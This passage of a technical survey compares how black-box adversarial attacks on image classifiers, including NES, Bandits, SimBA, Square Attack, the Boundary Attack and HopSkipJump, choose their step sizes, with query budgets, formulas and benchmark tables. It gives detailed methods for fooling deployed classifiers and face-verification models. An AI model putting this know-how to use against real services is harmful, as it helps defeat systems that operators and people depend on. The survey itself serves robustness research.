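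Both versions need many queries because each update changes so little. Bhagoji and colleagues counted about 510,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image for ZOO, 67 times as many as their grouped attack used for a similar success rate.

### A fixed step and a backtracking search

The ImageNet attack of Ilyas and colleagues is called NES after natural evolution strategies, the family of optimisers it draws on. These optimisers try to improve the average loss over random points around the current image, which here amounts to a two-sided gradient estimate along random directions. NES takes a sign step of 0.01 for every image, and with this fixed length it reached a 99.2% success rate when it had access to all the class probabilities.

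When the service returns only the top class and its probability, a targeted attacker who starts from the original photograph can't see the probability of the wanted class. The partial-information version therefore starts from a photograph of the wanted class. It clips this photograph so that every pixel value is within 0.5 of the original, then tightens the limit towards 0.05 while keeping the wanted class as the top class.

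In each iteration, the attack estimates the gradient of the target class's probability and tries a step with the maximum learning rate, η_max. If the target class is no longer in the classifier's output, the attack tries shorter steps in the same direction, checking each with one query. If η falls below a minimum, η_min, the attack leaves the image unchanged, loosens the limit again and halves the amount by which it will tighten the limit next time.

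The acceptance test is much weaker than the Armijo condition, since a step can pass even if it lowers the target class's probability. The test is meant to keep that class among those the classifier returns scores for.

This version uses a median of 49,624 queries, many of which are needed whatever the value of η. At the published rate of 0.001 per iteration, tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 iterations, or 22,500 queries at 50 per estimate. Ilyas and colleagues did not run the same attack with a fixed step, so their results don't show how many queries the backtracking search saves.

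### Better directions at the same step size

In Ilyas and colleagues' sign experiment in *Prior Convictions*, a single step usually fooled the classifier when about 60% of its signs matched the gradient's. Even that accuracy takes many queries to reach. The ImageNet classifier Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values. If all the gradient's components had the same size, getting 60% of their signs right would take about 17,000 random directions, each needing at least one query.

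NES works with much less accurate estimates. In the same paper, it used 100 queries per estimate, which on the same assumption gets fewer than 51% of the signs right. It still fooled Inception v3 on 77.8% of images within 10,000 queries, and its successful attacks took an average of 1,735 queries, or about 17 steps.

The paper's own attack, usually called Bandits, carries its estimate of the gradient over from one step to the next. Each iteration uses two queries to adjust the estimate along one random direction, then moves the image along the new estimate. This works because the gradient changes slowly along the attack's path. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, and they remained correlated even with ℓ2 steps of 4.0, a typical size for the entire perturbation budget. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the full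 version stores one value per colour for each tile of 6 × 6 pixels.

| ℓ∞ attack on Inception v3 | Failures within 10,000 queries | Average queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandits, running guess only | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandits, running guess and tiles | 4.6% | 703 |

Ilyas and colleagues tuned both attacks by grid search, which tries combinations of settings from a list, and got an image step of 0.01 for both. Bandits' gain over NES therefore came from better directions and from moving the image more often, after every two queries rather than every hundred.

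They then reused the Inception v3 settings on other networks. With an ℓ2 budget, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images on VGG-16, against 11.6% for NES. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, found a bug in the Bandits code, which had chosen test images without scaling the pixels as the network expected. After they fixed it, Bandits failed on 10.2%, so the original figure is not evidence of a badly chosen step. They gave no corrected figure for NES, so it is unclear which attack does better on VGG-16.

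### What Hayes varied

The abstract of Hayes's note on black-box attacks reports that two-sided gradient estimates "are not sensitive to scaling parameters". The scaling parameter in the experiments is the probing radius μ, which Hayes varied a hundredfold. He also tried three distributions of random directions and compared one-sided with two-sided estimates. He did not vary the update step size η, so his result is compatible with η being decisive.

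Even for μ, the insensitivity is partly due to the generous query limit. Every two-sided attack eventually succeeded, but those with smaller radii took more queries. With a limit of 15,000 queries instead of a million, attacks with the largest radius would have succeeded on more than half of the images, and those with the smallest on fewer than half.

The right radius also depends on the loss and on how precisely the service reports its scores. Bhagoji and colleagues used μ = 0.01 with a loss based on differences between raw class scores, but needed μ = 1 with cross-entropy. For CIFAR-10, the smaller value is a hundredth of one pixel level. When they rounded the probabilities to two decimals without changing the attack settings, none of their gradient-estimating attacks succeeded on more than 28% of images. A probe that small would seldom change a rounded score, so rounding may protect less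 against wider probes.

### SimBA's fixed step

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which changes an image without estimating a gradient. SimBA picks a random direction q from a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1 and tries adding ηq to the image. If the probability of the true class falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting ηq, and if that doesn't lower the probability either, it leaves the image unchanged. It never picks the same direction twice. In the pixel version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In the discrete cosine transform (DCT) version, each direction is a smooth wave pattern across the image.

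Guo and colleagues fixed η at 0.2 and described the attack as "not overly sensitive" to it. Their evidence is a plot for one ImageNet photograph, in which the average fall in probability was almost proportional to η. Either adding or subtracting a step lowered the probability for 98% of the wave patterns and 73% of the pixel directions.

This shows that SimBA makes progress over a range of step sizes, but the cost still depends on η. Suppose each accepted step lowers the probability by cη, and the attack needs a total fall of D. Because the steps are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up, so the number of steps T and the final ℓ2 change are

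$$T = \frac{D}{c\eta}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \eta\sqrt{T} = \sqrt{\frac{D\eta}{c}}$$

Doubling the step size η halves the number of steps and makes the change to the image about 41% larger. An attacker with few queries should therefore use a larger step than one with a tight perturbation budget.

With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the step size η also limits how many steps SimBA can take. A budget of 5 allows 625 steps of 0.2. After that, SimBA can't improve, because its steps are perpendicular and later ones can't cancel earlier mistakes. With this budget on Inception v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured failure rates of 35.5% for SimBA, 9.8% for Bandits and 7.1% for their own attack.

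They also tuned SimBA's step size by grid search for two other tasks. For targeted attacks on ImageNet they chose 0.03, which allows about 27,800 steps within a budget of 5. For a network trained to resist attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they chose 0.5. These values differ by a factor of 17, so a step size that suits one task can be far too large or too small for another.

In its original tests on the ImageNet network ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries. Bandits succeeded on 80.5% with 5,251 and NES on 85.4% with 28,174, but both ran with their default settings. Guo and colleagues wrote that choosing η adaptively would likely improve SimBA. One way to do this would be to fit a parabola to the scores at the current image and at a point on either side of it, as Newton's method does in ZOO. A later attack, BABIES, guides its updates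 by quadratic interpolation of the loss, according to the survey and benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023).

### Square Attack's schedule

Square Attack is a random search that keeps every pixel value at the edge of an ℓ∞ budget, unless the valid pixel range prevents it. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value shifted by +ε or −ε. In each iteration it picks a square at a random position, draws a new sign for each colour channel, and applies it across the square. It keeps the change if the loss falls. Each value either stays the same or changes by 2ε, so the length of the step depends on how many values change.

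A step schedule sets the size of the square. The attacker chooses p, the initial share of the image that the square covers, and the attack halves this share at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of a planned 10,000. For a 224 × 224 image with ε = 0.05 and the recommended p of 0.05, the schedule works out as follows.

| From iteration | Share of the image | Side of the square, in pixels | Longest possible ℓ2 step |
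|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 | 1.0 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 | 0.7 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 | 0.5 |

The attack rescales the schedule to the total number of queries the attacker is prepared to send, so the step at query 100 depends on that total.

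Andriushchenko and colleagues tested values of p from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50. The attack never failed, and it averaged fewer than 140 queries at every value, compared with 73 at the recommended one. A 32-fold range of initial areas changed the average number of queries by less than a factor of two. However, this network was easy to attack. At the recommended value, half of the attacks succeeded within 11 queries, when the schedule had barely begun.

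The ablation varies the initial area but not the halving times. Andriushchenko and colleagues justify those times by analogy with gradient methods, which also shorten their steps as they go. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't establish whether the times are well chosen, because it covers a variant of the attack with different random signs and a fixed step size. For harder tasks, the researchers changed p considerably, to 0.01 for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 0.8 for MNIST networks trained to resist attacks.

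The shape of the update mattered more than its initial size. Changing the same number of pixels but scattering them over the image with independent signs raised the average from 73 queries to 401. Squares with independent signs took an average of 153. The largest possible step had the same length in all three cases, so the difference came from the step's direction. Image networks combine neighbouring pixels in their first layers, and shifting a solid block of pixels by one colour affects those layers more than scattered changes do.

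*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) replaces the fixed schedule for the size of the square with a learned controller. The controller sets the size from the iteration number and the share of recent trials that succeeded.

### Choosing a target class early

An untargeted attack that only lowers the true class's probability can waste queries by pushing first towards one wrong class and then towards another. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) reduce the number of queries by running such an attack briefly, checking which wrong class scores highest, and then targeting that class. Their method does not change how the attack sets its steps.

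The experiments tested SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits on five ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images each. Each attack ran in three modes: untargeted, with early commitment, and with a target taken from the outcome of an earlier untargeted run. This made 4,500 runs in all. The perturbation budget was 8/255 per value, tighter than the 0.05 common in earlier tests. The limit was 10,000 iterations for SimBA and Square Attack and 5,000 for Bandits. The table gives success rates without and with early commitment.

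| Network | SimBA | Square Attack, cross-entropy loss | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% → 78% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 35% |
| VGG-16 | 84% → 85% | 100% → 100% | 49% → 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% → 70% | 81% → 94% | 25% → 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% → 52% | 100% → 100% | 28% → 24% |

The first figure in each pair is also a more recent measurement of the original attack. SimBA's 43% on ResNet-50 is far below the 98.6% reported in 2019, but the 2019 test set no fixed limit on the size of the change.

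Early commitment raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 by 27 percentage points without changing the step mechanism. Switching at any point from iteration 5 to iteration 500 gave statistically indistinguishable results. The choice of class mattered a great deal, as SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 14% and Square Attack's to 53% when the target was a random wrong class.

The benefit of early commitment depends on the loss. Square Attack normally uses a margin loss, which already follows the strongest wrong class, so Tariolle and Yger switched it to cross-entropy to isolate the effect. In a longer test on ResNet-50, early commitment raised the success rate with cross-entropy from 85.0% to 98.0%. With the margin loss, the rate was 98.7% with or without early commitment. They also found no significant benefit on two networks trained to resist attacks, where the attack on most images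 either succeeded within 100 iterations or was still failing at the iteration limit. Early commitment doesn't help against a detector, because there is only one wrong class.

### Searching fewer directions

Another way to save queries is to search only directions that are likely to matter. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, start from the network's linear approximation at the original image. If w is the gradient of the best wrong class's score minus the gradient of the true class's score, and the true class leads by b, the smallest ℓ2 change that closes the gap is

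$$\delta^* = \frac{b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

This change is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 dimensions, compared with 150,528 pixel values in a 224 × 224 image. The same holds for each step of a gradient-based attack, although the space can change as the image changes.

A black-box attacker doesn't know which 1,000 dimensions these are. Liu and colleagues approximate them using a reference model that the attacker owns and images that need not come from the target's training data. They compute gradients on the reference model, keep the most important components and train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and reconstructs it. An existing black-box attack then draws its random directions from the space the autoencoder has learned. In their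 tests, this improved both score-based and label-only attacks, including when the reference model and images differed substantially from the target's.

Their direct evidence for low rank is less convincing. Across 1,000 images per setting, they treated each colour channel as a matrix and found that about 70% of the relative changes in its singular values were close to zero on ImageNet. This describes the pattern within a single image's perturbation, but the attack relies on gradients from different images and models sharing a small set of directions. The improved attacks are better evidence for that.

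If the smaller space contains the whole gradient, the attacker can also take longer steps. With 50 directions per estimate and the same curvature limit, the optimal-step formula gives a step about 12 times as long in 1,000 dimensions as in 150,528. An attacker who adopts such a method but keeps the old step size would miss much of the benefit.

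## Label-only experiments that set the step by success rate

An attacker who sees only labels can measure an altered image's distance to the original without querying the model, and can use one query to check whether the model misclassifies the image. Several label-only attacks set their step sizes by how often the model misclassifies their altered images. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues was the first of these to work on large image networks.

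### How the Boundary Attack moves

The attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to a different class from the original image. If any wrong class will do, the attack draws random pixel values until it finds such an image. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class.

In each trial, the attack draws Gaussian noise, scales it to a set length and projects the result onto a sphere around the original image, so the image moves but stays the same distance from the original. One query checks whether the model still misclassifies the image. If so, the attack moves the image slightly towards the original and checks again. If the second check also succeeds, the result becomes the current image. If either check fails, the attack keeps the previous image and draws new noise.

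The two step sizes, η_side and η_in, are fractions of the current distance to the original, so the moves get shorter as the attack closes in even if neither fraction changes. Brendel and colleagues adjust η_side on the assumption that the decision boundary is roughly flat over a short enough step, in which case about half of all sideways moves should leave the input misclassified. The attack shortens the step if the share is far below half and lengthens it if the share is close to half or higher. The inward step has its own success rate, counted over the trials that passed the sideways check. The attack has converged when η_in reaches zero.

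The paper gives no exact thresholds for the inward step. ARES, an attack library, lengthens steps when more than 50% of recent trials succeed and shortens them when fewer than 20% do. It calculates these rates from the last 100 sideways checks and the last 30 inward ones. In Foolbox, the library that holds the reference implementation, both steps start at 0.01, and each adjustment multiplies or divides the step by 1.5.

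Suppose an attack with these settings is at a distance of 10 from the original, so both moves are 0.1 long. If only 14 of the last 100 sideways moves left the image misclassified, both steps fall from 0.01 to 0.0067. If only 3 of the last 30 inward moves succeeded, η_in falls again, to 0.0044. The next trial then moves the image 0.067 sideways and 0.044 inwards. Foolbox stops when η_in drops below 0.0000001, which takes 29 more reductions than increases, starting from 0.01.

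Small coding errors can disable the rule. The ARES code, as documented, does not record the outcomes of the trials, so the step sizes never change. Results from that version would not be a fair test of the Boundary Attack.

### What a flat boundary predicts

Even on a perfectly flat boundary, fewer than half of the sideways moves may succeed, because the sphere curves. Let D be the current distance to the original and D₀ the distance from the original to the nearest point on the boundary. If the current image lies exactly on the boundary and has d values, the chance that a sideways move stays misclassified is about

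$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\eta_{side}\sqrt{d}}{2\sqrt{(D/D_0)^2-1}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With Foolbox's starting step of 0.01, this gives the following success rates.

| Current distance D | CIFAR-10 image | 224 × 224 ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 D₀ | 49% | 42% |
| 2 D₀ | 44% | 13% |
| 1.1 D₀ | 27% | 0.001% |

A low success rate can therefore mean either that the boundary is curved or that the attack is near the best distance it can reach. Shortening the step is the right response in both cases.

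The same model shows how the two steps should relate. A complete move succeeds if a standard normal draw exceeds

$$\left(\frac{\eta_{side}}{2}+\frac{\eta_{in}}{\eta_{side}}\right)\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{(D/D_0)^2-1}}$$

For a given inward step, this threshold is lowest when η_in = η_side²/2. The attack then makes the most progress per trial when about 28% of sideways moves and 12% of complete moves succeed. Aiming for 50% success on sideways moves would make the steps too short on such a boundary, although ARES's band of 20% to 50% includes the best value. In a real run, the image often lies slightly beyond the boundary, which raises both rates.

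### Distances close to those of gradient-based attacks

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 250 from ImageNet. They compared it with three attacks that use the true gradient: FGSM; DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation; and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which runs a slower optimisation with ADAM. The table shows their median squared distances as root-mean-square changes per pixel value, on the 0–255 scale.

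| Untargeted attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52 | 1.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DeepFool | 16.7 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 12.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Boundary Attack | 15.3 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The Boundary Attack's distances were within 28% of the best gradient-based attack's on every network and slightly smaller on CIFAR-10. In targeted attacks, its distances were 5% to 32% larger than those of Carlini–Wagner. Ten runs on the same image each ended at one of two solutions with similar distances, so the random starting point had little effect on the final distance.

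These results show that an attack can find very small changes from labels alone if it makes enough queries. On ResNet-50 the attack used 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images. DeepFool ran the network forwards 7 times and backwards 37 times, and Carlini–Wagner ran it 16,000 times in each direction. Few attackers of a commercial service could send a million queries about one picture. They would also gain little from such precision, because saving the image with whole-number pixel values would largely erase a typical change of 0.08 levels.

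Software defaults stop the attack much earlier. Foolbox currently allows 25,000 steps, and an older version, described in *Decision-based attacks*, allowed 5,000 iterations of up to 25 trials each. A run with either setting probably won't reach the published distances on ImageNet.

Brendel and colleagues report no runs with fixed steps, so their results don't show how much adjusting the steps contributes. They found that using only labels helped most clearly against defensive distillation, a training method that leaves a network with almost no usable gradient. FGSM failed on distilled networks, while the distance between the Boundary Attack's adversarial images and the originals grew by only 8% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10.

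### When the attacker has only a few thousand queries

In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) adapted the Boundary Attack for attackers with at most 15,000 queries. With so few queries, they found that the success statistics were "very noisy" and that using them to adjust the step size did more harm than good. They give no figures for this comparison.

Delay may be as much of a problem as noise. If 30% of sideways moves succeed, collecting 30 inward checks takes about 100 sideways checks, or 130 queries in total. Reducing η_in a hundredfold takes 12 reductions by a factor of 1.5, or roughly 1,600 queries if each reduction waits for a new set of inward checks. That is about 0.1% of a run of 1.2 million queries, but about a tenth of a budget of 15,000.

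Brunner and colleagues replaced the statistics with a count of consecutive failures. Both steps shrink towards zero as the count rises and return to their original values after any success. They also reset after 50 failures in a row, in case the attack is stuck, as it often was with ordinary Gaussian noise.

This rule reacts within a few queries, but it doesn't store the step length that worked. Brunner and colleagues found that after about 10,000 queries it wasted many of them, because it kept returning to steps that had become too long. For example, if the steps shrank evenly over 50 trials and only moves below a tenth of the original length could succeed, each success would come after about 45 failures. Brunner and colleagues suggest partly restoring the original adjustment at that stage, or shrinking the steps on a schedule.

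They also changed the starting steps from 0.01 in both directions, as in the original code, to 0.05 sideways and 0.002 inwards. This made candidates succeed more often and the attack get stuck less. The flat-boundary model supports this choice. For a sideways step of 0.05, it gives an inward step of 0.00125, close to theirs. For a sideways step of 0.01, it gives 0.00005, so the original inward step is 200 times too long and the attack has to use queries to reduce it.

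Most of the paper is about choosing better sideways directions. Its tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, and the Inception v3 network. An attack counted as successful if it got within an ℓ2 distance of 25.89, which is the length of a change of 0.05 to every value. Brunner and colleagues tried three sources of better directions:

- Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, in place of independent noise for each pixel
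- a mask that concentrates the change where the current image still differs most from the original
- the gradient of a substitute model, mixed into the random direction

| Directions | Success after 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| With substitute gradient | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| With mask | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| Perlin noise | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% |
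| All three | 10% | 48% | 85% |

The first row seems to use the new step rule too, since Brunner and colleagues suggest that their settings may explain why the plain attack did better than in earlier work. The rise from 33% to 85% is therefore evidence for better directions, not for the reset rule. On the same images, the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues had no successes within 15,000 queries and first succeeded after 276,000.

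The attack also took second place in the targeted track of a 2018 competition that allowed 1,000 queries per image. Against the five best defended models, the median ℓ2 distance was 20.2 with Gaussian noise, 15.1 with Perlin noise and 9.5 with substitute gradients added.

### Evolutionary attacks and the one-fifth rule

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, combined the sideways and inward moves into one candidate, which takes one query to test. The attack adds random noise to the current image, moves it a fraction η_in of the way to the original, and keeps the result if it is misclassified and closer to the original than before. The inward move is essential because their theorem implies that noise alone, at the scale they use and spread over all 37,632 values of a face image, would bring the image closer in at most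 about one trial in 35,000.

They set the scale of the noise to a hundredth of the current distance and leave that fraction fixed. For η_in they use the one-fifth rule, in the form

$$\eta_{in}\leftarrow\eta_{in}\cdot\exp\left(P-\tfrac{1}{5}\right)$$

where P is the success rate over several recent trials. If half of them succeed, the step grows by 35%. If none do, it shrinks by 18%. On the flat boundary described above, aiming for a 20% success rate gives about 86% of the best possible progress per trial, provided the sideways step is matched to the inward one.

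The attack also learns which pixels to change. After each success, it increases the noise variance in the coordinates that moved most. It changes only a twentieth of the coordinates at a time, favouring those with high variance. It draws the noise on a 45 × 45 grid and enlarges it to the image's size.

The main tests were on face verification, which uses a similarity score to determine whether two photographs show the same person. The table gives results for attacks that stop the SphereFace model from matching two photographs of one person, averaged over 500 pairs, and for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images. The figures are again root-mean-square changes in pixel levels, converted from the average squared change.

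| Model and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace, Boundary Attack | 39 | 25 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| SphereFace, evolutionary attack | 10 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50, Boundary Attack | 52 | 37 | 17 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50, evolutionary attack | 21 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 |

On SphereFace, the evolutionary attack's change was about a tenth as large after 5,000 queries but only slightly smaller after 100,000. The advantage is largest at the query counts where Brunner and colleagues found the original adjustment harmful.

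An ablation on SphereFace gives some idea of how much of this comes from the step rule. After 10,000 queries, a version without the learned variances, coordinate selection or smaller grid reached a change of 4.1 levels, compared with 6.7 for the Boundary Attack. This version still used the one-fifth rule, but it also needed only one query per trial and scaled its noise differently, so the rule may account for only part of the gap. Adding the learned variances and coordinate selection reduced the change to 3.3 levels, and adding the smaller grid reduced it to 1.5. Choosing better directions therefore helped more than the step rule could have.

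Later work automated the design of the moves and kept the success-rate rule. *AutoDA* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used program search to find label-only attacks that perform about as well as the best human-designed ones. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had language models write the function that proposes the next image. It took its step adjustment from *AutoDA* and gave the function a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that rises when more candidates are misclassified and falls when fewer are. Its attacks beat existing ones on CIFAR-10. Every candidate program used the same step adjustment, so the gain came from the proposed moves.

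*EvolBA* (2024) is an evolutionary attack that does not set the step by success rate. In each generation, it tests a group of random candidates, 39 for a 224 × 224 image, and uses them to choose a direction. It first tries a step equal to the distance to the original image divided by the square root of the generation number, then halves the step until the new image is misclassified.

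## Label-only experiments that search for the step along a line

HopSkipJump, the label-only attack of Chen and colleagues, keeps no record of past successes and uses step halving to find the length of each step. It usually needs far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack, but much of that advantage probably comes from better directions, and there is less evidence for the benefit of step halving itself.

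### One iteration of HopSkipJump

The attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as the original blended with enough random noise. It then repeats these operations:

1. A binary search along the straight line to the original finds a misclassified image very close to the decision boundary.
2. The attack queries random points around this image and combines the answers into a direction that leads further into the wrong class's region.
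3. At iteration t, with the image at distance D from the original, the attack tries a step of D/√t in that direction. It halves the step until the model misclassifies the new image.
4. Another binary search towards the original returns the image to the boundary, and the next iteration begins there.

To estimate the direction, the attack draws B random directions u_b of length 1. Let φ_b be +1 if the model misclassifies the probe x_t + μu_b and −1 if it doesn't, and let φ̄ be the average answer. The estimate is

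$$g=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b$$

Subtracting the average reduces the noise when the image is slightly off the boundary and most answers agree. In the ℓ2 version, the image moves along g and then back toward the original in a straight line. The ℓ∞ version steps along the sign of g instead and replaces the straight line with clipping.

For a CIFAR-10 image at iteration 4 and a distance of 4.0, the binary search takes 18 queries. It stops when the remaining interval is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line, or about 1/170,000 for d = 3,072. Estimating the direction takes 100√t probes, which is 200 at this iteration. If the boundary is nearly flat, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.20 with the true gradient, compared with 0.25 if the probes had returned exact slopes.

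The first trial step is 4.0/√4 = 2.0. If the wrong class occupies a ball of radius 4, steps longer than 2 × 0.20 × 4 = 1.6 leave the ball on the far side, so the step of 2.0 fails and the step of 1.0 succeeds. The iteration has used 220 queries, 200 of them to estimate the direction.

At this rate, the 25,000 queries that Chen and colleagues allowed per image are enough for about 50 iterations, and 250 queries would run out before the end of the second iteration. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) use a substitute model to guide a label-only attack with budgets of 100 and 250 queries. They report about five times the success rate of the attacks they compared it with.

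### Why the first trial length still matters

Step halving checks only the class of the new image, not its distance from the original. On a flat boundary it never rejects a step, because the estimated direction always points at least slightly into the wrong class's region. It therefore accepts a step that is too long, even if the image ends up further from the original than before.

Let D₀ again be the distance to the nearest point on a flat boundary, and let c be the cosine between the estimated direction and the true gradient. If the error in the direction is perpendicular to the line back to the original, the distance after the return to the boundary is

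$$D_{new}=\frac{D_0\sqrt{D^2+2\eta c D_0+\eta^2}}{D_0+\eta c}$$

With D = 4.0, D₀ = 2.0 and c = 0.20, different step lengths give these results.

| Step η | New distance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.89 |
| 1.0 | 3.84 |
| 1.25 | 3.83 |
| 2.0 | 3.87 |
| 4.0 | 4.24 |

HopSkipJump's first trial of 2.0 gains about three quarters of what the best step would. A first trial equal to the whole distance would pass the test and leave the image worse off. The best length is

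$$\eta^*=\frac{c\,(D^2-D_0^2)}{D_0(1-c^2)}$$

This is 31% of the current distance when D is twice D₀, but only 4% when D is 1.1 times D₀. The step should therefore shrink faster than the distance, and dividing by √t achieves this without requiring the value of D₀.

### The probing radius

In the main text, Chen and colleagues set the probing radius to μ = D/d, or 0.0013 for the CIFAR-10 image above. Curvature is one reason for such a small value. If G is the length of the margin's gradient at the boundary and L limits its curvature, the average estimate has a cosine with the true gradient of at least

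$$1-\frac{9L^2\mu^2d^2}{8G^2}$$

To keep this bound the same for larger images, μ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

A very small radius causes a different problem, because the binary search never puts the image exactly on the boundary. A random probe is mostly parallel to the boundary, so it moves the image towards or away from it by only about μ/√d. If the image is much further from the boundary than that, nearly all probes return the same answer. The chosen stopping rule limits the gap to D/d^(3/2), which equals μ/√d. At that distance, about 16% of probes still land on the original class's side.

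The paper's appendix uses a radius ten times as large, which raises the worst-case share to 46%. Chen and colleagues compared this radius with radii 10 and 100 times smaller and larger, measuring how well each estimate matched the network's true gradient. Their chosen radius gave the most accurate directions on average. Subtracting the average answer helped most at poorly chosen radii.

Even the larger radius changes a typical pixel value by only 0.06 of a level, so saving a probe with whole-number pixel values would erase the change.

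### What the convergence theorem covers

The step rule comes from a theorem about a simplified attack. Let r_t be the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the current image and the line from the original to that image. When r_t = 1, the line meets the boundary at a right angle, as it does at the nearest boundary point. The theorem states that, for some constant C,

$$\eta_t=\frac{D_t}{t^q},\quad \tfrac12<q<1\quad\Rightarrow\quad 0\le 1-r_t\le C\,t^{\,q-1}$$

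The theorem assumes that the attack has the true gradient, targets a two-class model, returns exactly to the boundary after each step, and doesn't halve its steps. It also assumes that the margin is twice differentiable with limited curvature, and that its gradient doesn't vanish on the boundary. Even then, the attack may converge to a point that isn't the nearest one, since r_t can equal 1 elsewhere on a curved boundary.

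The rule used in practice has q = 1/2, the excluded lower end of the range. The bound improves as q decreases toward 1/2, but the proof requires the sum of 1/t^(2q) over all iterations to be finite. At q = 1/2 the terms are 1/t, and their sum grows without limit.

The proof of the rate also has a gap, because it assumes that the terms of a convergent sum shrink faster than 1/t, which is true of steadily decreasing terms but not in general. The rest of the argument shows that the attack comes arbitrarily close to a right angle at some iterations, but not how fast.

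HopSkipJump also works where the theorem's assumptions fail. Chen and colleagues tested it on a random forest that first converts each MNIST pixel to black or white, so the model has no gradient. With the conversion threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000.

### Seven step rules on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of setting the first trial step, using the ℓ2 attack on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

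| First trial step | Median distance over the run |
|---|---|
| D/√t | Best |
| Grid search over several lengths | Worse early on, later converging at a comparable rate |
| D/t | Slightly slower to fall |
| D, without decay | Slightly slower to fall |
| Constant 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0 | Worse |

The grid search scored each length by the distance after the return to the boundary. Each return takes a binary search, so ten lengths would need about 190 queries. That is more than the 100 probes in the first iteration but less than a third of the 656 in iteration 43, which may explain why the grid search caught up.

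No constant step suits both the early and late stages of an attack. On the same type of network, HopSkipJump's median distance fell from 0.56 after 1,000 queries to 0.13 after 20,000, so the first step tried under the √t rule fell from about 0.25 to about 0.02. Step halving can't lengthen a step that is too short, and it shortens one that is too long only if the class changes back.

All seven rules kept step halving, so the experiment shows that the starting length matters but not how much halving contributes. Measuring that would require running the √t rule without halving.

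### Distances reached with equal queries

The main comparison used the Boundary Attack and Opt, an attack that measures distances along rays. The table gives median ℓ2 distances.

| Task | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 1,000 | 6.14 | 6.79 | 2.46 |
| | 20,000 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
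| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | 1,000 | 7.83 | 8.21 | 2.53 |
| | 20,000 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack in every row, although the gap on MNIST had almost closed after 20,000 queries. The attacks differ in how they find directions as well as in how they set steps. The Boundary Attack discards failed trials, whereas HopSkipJump uses the result of every probe to estimate the direction.

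### Measuring the distance along a direction

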